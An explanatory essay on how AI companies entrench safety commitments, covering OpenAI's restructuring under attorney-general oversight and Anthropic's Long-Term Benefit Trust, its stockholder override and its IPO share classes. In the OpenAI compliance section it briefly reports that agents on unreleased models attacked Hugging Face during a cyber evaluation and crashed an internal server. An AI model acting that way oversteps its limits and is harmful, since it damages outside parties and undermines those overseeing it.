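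Founders who entrench a promise in the charter have to anticipate both reincorporation and a merger into a shell company with a different charter, because a veto over "amendments" may not apply to either. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a class of shareholders was entitled to vote on a merger because the charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Larkspur's special veto shares would need similar wording that also covers reincorporation.

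Scholars disagree about whether this freedom benefits shareholders. Easterbrook and Fischel thought companies would choose states with good laws for the same reason they would choose good charter terms. Bebchuk argues that states competing for incorporations have reason to favour managers on many important issues. *Explaining Delaware's Dominance* (2025) gives Easterbrook and Fischel's view some support, finding that companies with more institutional investors are much more likely to choose Delaware when they go public. But that is evidence only about investors' preferences. A state that earns fees from incorporations has little reason to protect people elsewhere from an AI company's products, especially as most of them cannot vote for its legislators.

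Some reforms that would help shareholders could harm outsiders. Bebchuk has proposed a federal rule that would let shareholders move a company to another state without the board's approval. Shareholders could use this rule to escape laws that entrench managers, but also to escape laws that require directors to put safety first.

Most European countries long prevented such moves by applying the law of the country where a company had its headquarters, so a German company could not avoid worker representation by registering in Britain. In 1999 the European Court of Justice opened the way for new companies to register elsewhere. Dammann reports that the number of businesses based in Germany that registered as British private companies rose from 807 in 2000 to 16,438 in 2006, then fell to 1,978 in 2010. Most were very small and wanted to avoid high incorporation fees. A later directive let established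 companies move too, but public companies showed little interest. Language, unfamiliar courts and the cost of changing legal systems may all have discouraged them. American companies face much lower barriers when they move between states.

Legislators can avoid the problem by regulating a company's conduct instead of its internal affairs. If California ordered the directors of AI companies to vote against releasing a model that had failed a test, a Delaware court might treat the order as corporate law and decline to apply it. If California instead prohibited anyone from offering such a model to Californians, the ban would apply to Larkspur wherever it was incorporated. The European Union's AI Act similarly applies to companies that offer powerful models in the EU, regardless of where they are incorporated.

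Larkspur could still stop selling in California, or persuade Congress to override the state's law. A federal statute would be harder to avoid because, as Easterbrook and Fischel wrote, "it is harder to move to France than to Nevada".

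## Which of OpenAI's founding commitments survived, and why?

Directors and shareholders can amend most corporate charters without asking anyone who represents the public. OpenAI had less freedom because it began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. In its early years it promised not to operate for private gain, to keep a nonprofit in control, to cap investors' profits, to put its mission ahead of profit, and to help a careful rival instead of racing it. The profit cap is gone. The nonprofit still appoints the board, but the mission now has strict priority only in decisions about safety and security. The promise to help a rival is still on OpenAI's website, but it has less legal force than before.

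### What OpenAI promised, and in which documents

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which gives its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and not "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers, advocates and former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's later restructuring. OpenAI also registered as a charity in California (OpenAI, 2017), where it is based, so the attorneys general of both Delaware and California could supervise it.

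In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left too little time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and would itself judge whether a rival qualified.

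In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The subsidiary's operating agreement, a contract that covered every investor and employee, gave the company's duty to the mission and to the principles of the 2018 OpenAI Charter "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes these terms in a letter to the attorneys general. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary through a wholly owned company. Most listed partnerships and LLCs have used their freedom under Delaware law to drop managers' duties or the liability for breaching them, but OpenAI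 used it to make the duties stricter.

The cap changed several times before OpenAI abandoned it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor, and that by 2021 Altman put the cap in the "single digits". In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the first investors' cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 200 times within four years. OpenAI made these changes by private contract, and the public learned of them late or only in part.

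### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their strongest power by dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Investors had no vote. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days. Fried and Reiter recount that all but one of the original directors left.

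Fried and Reiter think the directors dismissed Altman at least partly out of concern for the safety mission, but that doing so harmed the mission and nearly wiped out the investors. Some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start ventures that could compete with it. Nobody can know whether this set back the mission, because that depends on what would have happened if the directors had kept Altman or succeeded in removing him. The episode is clearer evidence of the limits of formal power. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make his staff work for anyone else, and the company was worth little without its staff.

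According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would keep some shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that this would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority shareholder. News reports valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company.

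In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and Not For Private Gain wrote to both Bonta and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings. On May 5 OpenAI reversed course and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Attorney General's Office (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings's office has an incentive to claim credit, but OpenAI also acknowledges long discussions with both offices. Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers still told Bonta in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General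 Action* (2025) that the petition rested on serious misconceptions about its charitable focus.

The plan OpenAI announced in May still removed the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI said a cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors. This is a weak reason, because if competition keeps profits modest, investors never reach the cap and lose nothing by it. Removing the cap matters only if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, which is the case the cap was for. A better, practical reason was that ordinary stock is much easier to sell to investors and give to employees than stakes with individually negotiated caps.

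Not For Private Gain also objected that "control" could mean very little. The nonprofit had managed the company until then, but as a shareholder it would elect the directors instead. It could fire a director who put profit first, but the replacement would have the same loose duty to balance the mission against profit and might make the same decision. The campaigners therefore asked the attorneys general to require a clause in the new company's charter that put the mission first in everything.

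### The terms of October 2025

They got that clause only for safety and security. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta signed a memorandum with the company. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the stock, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

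The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes a clause in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation that requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. For example, if delaying a new model by a month would cost $1 billion, directors could not consider that loss when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, but they could when deciding how much to spend on advertising it. Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue. A cut to the testing budget presumably does, but lobbying against a safety law might not, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation.

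The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a board member. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee its right of approval. OpenAI must send the contract to Bonta's office but does not have to publish it.

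The Foundation's other powers come from its Class N shares. As long as it holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create new stock that votes on directors. It can also veto amendments, including those made through a merger, that would particularly harm its rights as the Class N holder.

Ordinary shareholders' one power over the board is to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the certificate allows this by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's 26 percent counts in this vote, so if it opposes a removal, the others need about 67 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or 90 percent. At the stakes OpenAI reported in October 2025, they could not succeed without Microsoft,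 because everyone else held 47 percent. Shareholders also cannot choose the replacement. But the power could matter even if nobody uses it, because the Foundation may avoid appointing people whom investors would want to remove.

The attorneys general can still monitor OpenAI. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The notice requirement doesn't give the office a veto. The office would have three weeks to study the plan, at the Foundation's expense, and would then have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court. The memorandum lets the Foundation's directors decide whether to give up the Class N shares altogether, but the memorandum itself ends only if both sides agree in writing.

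The same people run both organisations, which weakens all these arrangements. In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also joined the company's board. OpenAI wanted the overlap to "avoid fragmented governance". But if the Foundation's board considered replacing the company's directors for neglecting the mission, most of its members would be judging themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, although his reinstatement supports Weissman's view.

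### Why control survived and the cap did not

The table shows what became of each promise. The last row covers a further commitment, that the nonprofit would decide what to do with AGI once OpenAI had built it.

| Promise | Where it was before October 2025 | Who wanted to change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private gain | The nonprofit's certificate | Nobody proposed repealing it | It still binds the Foundation, but the company's investors can make unlimited profits |
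| Profit cap | Contracts with investors | OpenAI and its investors | Gone, in exchange for ordinary stock |
| Nonprofit control | The subsidiary's operating agreement | OpenAI, under pressure to raise money | Reduced to appointing directors, vetoes and safety approvals |
| Mission before profit | The operating agreement | OpenAI | Kept for safety and security only |
| Helping a careful rival | The 2018 OpenAI Charter, backed by the operating agreement | Nobody openly | Still published, but absent from the company's certificate |
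| Nonprofit governance of AGI | Public statements, and limits on Microsoft's rights | OpenAI and Microsoft | Gone |

A natural explanation is that nonprofit control survived because OpenAI needed to satisfy the officials who enforce charity law, while nobody protected the cap. The first half fits the record well. The original plan would have ended nonprofit control, but OpenAI changed it while the attorneys general were reviewing it, and the final terms closely follow the conditions they set. OpenAI did not strictly need their consent, but they could have sued to stop the restructuring. SoftBank's deadline gave them more leverage, because even a lawsuit that only delayed the restructuring into 2026 could have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion in funding.

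The second half of the explanation is less convincing, because the same officials were responsible for protecting the cap. The nonprofit's right to all profits above the cap was a charitable asset, and protecting such assets is part of an attorney general's job. Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the restructuring was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view" when he agreed not to object. The officials apparently let OpenAI buy out the cap as long as the nonprofit received enough for it.

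Whether the nonprofit's 26 percent stake makes up for the claim it gave up depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Let *K* be the most that investors and employees could have received under all the caps combined, and *V* the company's total payouts. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received roughly *V* − *K* once payouts passed the caps. Under the new one, it receives 0.26*V*. The old structure was therefore better for the nonprofit if *V* is more than *K*/0.74, or about 1.35 times the caps. If *K* were $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old structure and would receive $312 billion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the figures would be $4 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

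This calculation leaves out the small stake the nonprofit already had and a warrant that gives the Foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed the warrant's size or the final caps, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap the warrant closes. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also gives the Foundation, whose committee can halt releases, a financial reason to prefer speed.

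Money could compensate the nonprofit for losing the profit cap more easily than for losing control. Investors also had less reason to fight over control than over the cap. SoftBank completed its investment after the October restructuring, so ordinary stock without a cap was evidently enough for it, even though the nonprofit kept its power over the board.

OpenAI's managers may even have wanted the nonprofit to keep some power. *Not For Private Gain* cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit that would help fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. This fits Bebchuk and Hamdani's theory that companies keep the rules that protect their managers. The Class N shares stop investors from sacrificing the mission for profit, but they also make the current directors very hard to replace.

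Charity law probably saved nonprofit control from the December 2024 plan, and it helped that investors gave up little under the version that survived. OpenAI is a single case, so it can't show how much each cause mattered. The attorneys general had as much power to protect the mission-first duty as to protect control, but they settled for keeping that duty in one category of decisions, which shows the limits of relying on officials.

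The attorneys general also had other aims. The memorandum opens with OpenAI's contribution to California's economy, including thousands of jobs, and its first term keeps the company's headquarters in the state. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists that commitment beside the ones on safety and charitable assets. Another term deals with risks to teenagers. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* suggests that changes to ChatGPT for users in mental health crises, announced the day before the settlement, also helped persuade the officials. An attorney general may represent the public better than shareholders do, but mostly represents the voters of one state.

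### Has OpenAI kept to the new terms?

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of the commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more because too little information was public. It rated three "potentially noncompliant" and the other four partial, uncertain or not yet due. The campaigners found no definite breach, even though they had fought the restructuring and had no reason to be generous. But they could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments, which shows how little outsiders can check.

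The best evidence that the safety committee has real power comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee did this, so the delays may have been short or minor.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. The agents were running on unreleased models, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them, although the committee is also supposed to oversee safety during development. Not For Private Gain reports that on June 27 OpenAI staff traced suspicious behaviour by agents to the evaluation but advised that OpenAI did not have to stop it. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, three days after agents had crashed an internal server. It is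 not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that they had dedicated staff. In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued over the attack and named both the Foundation and the company as defendants.

In October 2026 campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Under the memorandum, the Foundation had a year to have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of its eleven directors still serve on both boards. The report card also criticises OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders have invested, such as a $20 billion contract with the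 chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own stakes in Cerebras. Under the memorandum, most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides which directors qualify.

OpenAI views its structure much more favourably, calling it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". That may be true, but it would not be reassuring, because few AI companies give anyone but investors and founders much power over the board.

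The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings (Fortune, 2026). Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, took this as a sign that the company now puts profits above the safety of its products. The change matters less legally than his reading suggests. The nonprofit's purpose, as Not For Private Gain quoted it from the certificate in April 2025, did not contain "safely", and the attorneys general required OpenAI to keep that purpose. The old operating agreement did refer to "safe" AGI, but it no longer governs the company.

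The promise to help a careful rival remains in the 2018 OpenAI Charter but is missing from the company's 2026 statement of principles. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes its contents as the principles that the company "will use" to pursue its mission. An attorney in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out five principles for OpenAI's work and does not mention the promise. Altman wrote only that OpenAI might at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, but this overstates the change. The 2018 text was still on OpenAI's website in September, and the company has not withdrawn it.

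Still, it would be hard to hold OpenAI to the promise. OpenAI can revise its 2018 Charter without the 21 days' notice that some other changes require, and it alone decides whether a competitor is "value-aligned". But the promise's condition may no longer be remote. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is even roughly right, a close competitor could have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain what it would do in that case.

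Private enforcement has not worked so far. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. It leaves the attorneys general best placed to enforce those promises.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that 42 attorneys general were investigating how the company handles users' safety and data and how it protects children. In September, Not For Private Gain still expected the offering in 2027 or sooner, and asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would survive it. Nothing in the memorandum ends either of them when the company lists. But the Foundation's share of the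 ordinary vote will shrink if OpenAI issues new stock and the Foundation does not buy any. If it fell from 26 to 15 percent, the other shareholders could remove a director with 78 percent of their votes instead of 90 percent.

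## Who can undo Anthropic's safety governance?

OpenAI's nonprofit kept some control of the business largely because two attorneys general could have gone to court to defend it. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no official has a comparable say over its mission. Its founders set it up as a public benefit corporation and later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission. The trust can elect most of the directors, but the founders also gave stockholders a way to overrule it. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, that power appears to belong to the founders and employees acting together.

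### How the trust works

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as experienced in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the trust's rules are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company.

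The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which has no claim on profits and exists to elect directors. Anthropic created it in 2023, at the end of a funding round. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the right to elect directors grew in stages until it covered a majority of the board. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses an AI model to check its facts, dates the final stage to November 2024. If that is right, the trust was slow to use its power, because it filled its fourth seat only in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

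The trust then lost its majority almost at once. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), describes the board in early October. Common stockholders had elected two directors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president. Preferred stockholders had elected one, and the other four seats belonged to the trust. But one of the trust's directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him, so they had chosen only three of the six directors in office. Under the September 2026 certificate, the chief executive normally breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided a three-to-three split between the trust's directors and the rest.

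The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the company's share prospectus as reported in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The company must notify them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. The trust would probably have to do so through the directors it can remove and replace.

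*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees serving in late October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Cuéllar was no longer a trustee. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds might be quick to notice a conflict of interest or a reckless chief executive, but they would need advice to judge whether a model's test results justified a halt.

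### The override in earlier certificates

Anthropic has described the trust as an experiment, and in 2023 it included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share rose as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected to have less need to experiment and more at stake by then.

Undoing Anthropic's safety governance required 75 percent of the voting power until November 2025 and 85 percent after that, excluding the trust's own stock, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026). A second route at first required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, and later required 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock.

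Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 percent could have given Anthropic's seven founders a veto over any attempt by investors to get rid of the trust. The founders own about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion in all. If there were 10 billion voting shares, the other stockholders would have 8.32 billion votes. Under the 75 percent rule they would need 7.5 billion, so they could overrule the trust against the founders' wishes if nearly all of them agreed. Under the 85 percent rule they would need 8.5 billion, more than they had.

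An 85 percent rule would also be almost unusable at a listed company. If 14 percent of shares went unvoted, as in one sample that Bebchuk and Hamdani cite, the override would need 99 percent of the votes cast. If 19 percent went unvoted, as in the other sample, it would fail even if nobody voted against it.

Earlier certificates gave investors another safeguard. For matters listed in a private agreement, Anthropic needed the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred stockholders. On a full board of seven, 61 percent means five votes, so the trust's four directors also needed the support of either the investors' director or one of the Amodeis. loops reports that the September 2026 certificate dropped this rule. On paper the change strengthened the trust, although the investors' director may have kept some powers under a separate contract. Because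 the list of matters was secret, outsiders cannot tell how much the rule had constrained anyone.

The September certificate also contained no way for stockholders to overrule the trust. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several other classes. Therefore, loops presumes that the override was in the trust agreement. This would make legal sense because the trust, as the only holder of Class T stock, could use Delaware's mandatory class vote to veto any charter amendment that abolished its rights. A trust agreement could get around that veto by letting stockholders replace the trustees or tell them how to vote.

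If Longterm Wiki is right that earlier certificates set out the thresholds themselves, Anthropic had moved the most important limit on its guardians from a public filing to a private contract. That contract soon became public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic attached the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders when it filed for its share offering on October 26.

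### What changed with the public offering

Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each in the offering, which closed on November 20. Anthropic also sold 313 million non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). The two sales raised about $119.5 billion before expenses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, three of which have votes but no claim on profits.

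| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9 percent of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes | No |
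| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is new, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The class consists of a single share, and issuing more Class A stock does not dilute it. Its vote also determines who fills the board seats that the trust does not control, so outside investors can no longer count on electing a director.

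Suppose again that there are 10 billion shares with one vote each, this time all Class A. The Class F share then carries about 10.04 billion votes, which is 50.1 percent of a total of 20.04 billion. An ordinary charter amendment needs more than half of the total, or just over 10.02 billion votes. If four of the seven founders agree, their one share is enough to pass the amendment, even if every Class A holder opposes it. That includes the people who bought stock in the offering, who have 5.6 percent of the votes.

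If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. Public shareholders then decide the outcome, but a bare majority of the votes cast may not be enough. For example, if holders of 8 billion Class A shares vote and holders of 2 billion do not, an amendment needs about 56 percent of the votes cast.

Control could end up with even fewer people. The Class F share disappears only after the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. With three left, two of them could direct a majority of the votes. If the founders each give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, as they have pledged, the seven would own about 2 percent of the company and still hold 50.1 percent of the general votes. Rijo also found that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their donated shares.

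Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee, by contrast, consists of Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, who both hold trust seats.

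### Who can now end the trust or change the mission?

The founders cannot use their Class F votes to elect or remove the trust's directors, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing them to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E stock, which Popular AI describes as a vote on specified protections. An employee who leaves for a competitor loses it.

Under the 2023 failsafe in Anthropic's earlier certificates, investors could remove the guardians if enough investors agreed. Under the override, Anthropic's founders and employees would make the decision instead. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they will generally be unable to affect any stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

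Anthropic's stated public benefit is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Unless its charter requires more, changing that statement takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the votes. If the trust has filled all its seats, its four directors could refuse to propose a change. Four founders could also vote a change down. Public shareholders could not start or stop the process.

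The founders and employees could get around the trust's directors in two steps. They could first overrule the trust, ending its directors' majority on the board. The new board could then propose a weaker mission, which the founders' 50.1 percent would be enough to approve. Employees would vote in the second step only if Class E's voting rights cover changes to the mission. The mission's security therefore depends largely on whether employees are willing to defend the trust.

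Anthropic has planned for the loss of both special shares. If the Class F share lapses, the company will switch to a classified board, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. As long as the trust elects four of the seven directors, the switch hardly matters, because investors who won every other seat would still be in the minority. It would matter more if the trust were gone too, because a classified board slows a hostile takeover.

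In discussing the trust's shares, the prospectus mentions a need to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that if someone with no duty to the mission acquired the shares, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions are weak protection because directors only have to balance the mission against other interests. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic also has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

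### Does the override make the trust powerless?

Critics objected to the override long before the offering. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also criticizes Anthropic for keeping the details secret. Anthropic has since answered that criticism by filing the trust agreement, about three years after creating the trust.

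The first complaint is stronger than the high thresholds make it appear, because an override can influence trustees even if stockholders never use it. Trustees who expect to lose their power if they block a profitable model may decide not to block it, and nobody outside would learn that the override had influenced them. But an override that needs 85 percent of the votes is a weak threat unless the founders support it. If the founders and employees now control the override, the trust can safely defy outside investors but not the people whose work it supervises.

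Fried and Reiter see the same clause, which they call a "kill switch", as a sensible precaution. Most scholars who doubt that guardians can protect a mission expect them to do too little, because AI companies need investors' money, strategic partners, their founders' goodwill and employees paid partly in stock, all of which push towards profit. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot replace them, and nobody can tie their pay to how much they benefit humanity, because that cannot be measured. They therefore have little reason to be careful with investors' money and no reliable incentive to pursue the mission well. At worst, they harm investors and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

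### The Ben & Jerry's case

The main example is Ben & Jerry's. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after it went public in 1984 by holding a separate class of shares. Under the 2000 agreement that created the independent board, Unilever kept control of operations and finances, and the directors who guarded the social mission chose their own successors.

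For about twenty years, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents of the decision boycotted Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. An activist investor became involved, and Unilever's chief executive later resigned. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the fight, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The boycott may not have caused all of the loss, because many things affect the share price of a company that size.

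The directors also failed by their own standards. Before Unilever overrode them in 2022, they could have refused to renew the licence each time it expired, because the licensee needed Ben & Jerry's consent. Afterwards, they had no power to stop sales that they considered inconsistent with the company's mission. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses, so the directors' further decisions could no longer affect it.

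Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 as a second case of double trouble. Investors in OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's had no power to remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, suggest that Anthropic may have avoided a similar crisis because its investors did have that power. But two failures among three companies is thin evidence, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked tolerably for two decades before it failed. Anthropic's trust was also only three years old and, as far as anyone knows, had never tried to stop anything.

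### From ice cream to AI

Some of what went wrong at Ben & Jerry's would be less likely at Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's independent directors could announce a decision about the licence, but Unilever controlled the business and could work around them. The trust's directors sit on the board that oversees all of Anthropic, and Anthropic has no parent company that could hand a disputed model to somebody else. The decision about Israel also drew Ben & Jerry's into a political conflict that divided its customers. Refusing to release a model that had failed a safety test would be closer to the purpose for which Anthropic created the trust. But "the long-term benefit of humanity" is at least as vague as a social mission, and trustees could use it to justify almost any decision.

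An AI company's guardians could also defeat their own purpose by halting a model if researchers then moved to a less cautious company and customers bought a similar model from a rival. Fried and Reiter argue that one or two companies with guardians are unlikely to do society much good, because competitors will rush to take the opportunities those companies give up.

An AI company can also do far more harm than an ice cream company. Suppose that guardians whom nobody can remove have a 10 percent chance each year of making a bad decision that does 50 units of harm, and a 1 percent chance of stopping a release that would have done 1,000. On average, they cause 5 units of harm a year and prevent 10, so they are worth having. If the most harm an ice cream company could do was 20 units, the same guardians would still cause 5 but prevent only 0.2. An AI company can therefore be right to accept a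 risk of double trouble that an ice cream company would be foolish to accept.

This conclusion depends heavily on what competitors do. If rivals would cause the same harm in 80 percent of the cases in which the guardians stopped a release, the expected benefit would fall from 10 to 2, and the guardians would no longer be worth their cost. In this example, they break even when rivals would cause the same harm in half of those cases. Removable guardians might make fewer costly mistakes, but, as the critics argue, they might also fail to stop the dangerous release. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they don't claim to know whether society would be better off without one.

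Their defence of the kill switch also assumes that investors hold it. If the founders and employees hold it instead, investors have to rely on these insiders to restrain the trust. The insiders do have reason to protect the share price, since the founders' stock was worth about $139 billion at $83 a share, before the donations they have pledged. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* that Fried and Reiter cite, calls employees with stock "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than the mission. Anthropic's employees may be different, since many presumably joined because of its mission. But the closest precedent is discouraging, because most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when its board dismissed Altman.

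Fried and Reiter predicted that few companies would deliberately choose guardians whom investors could not remove. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has come close to doing so, and investors still bought more than $90 billion of its Class A stock. They may not have been endorsing the trust, since anyone who wanted a share of one of the fastest-growing companies in the world had to accept its governance.

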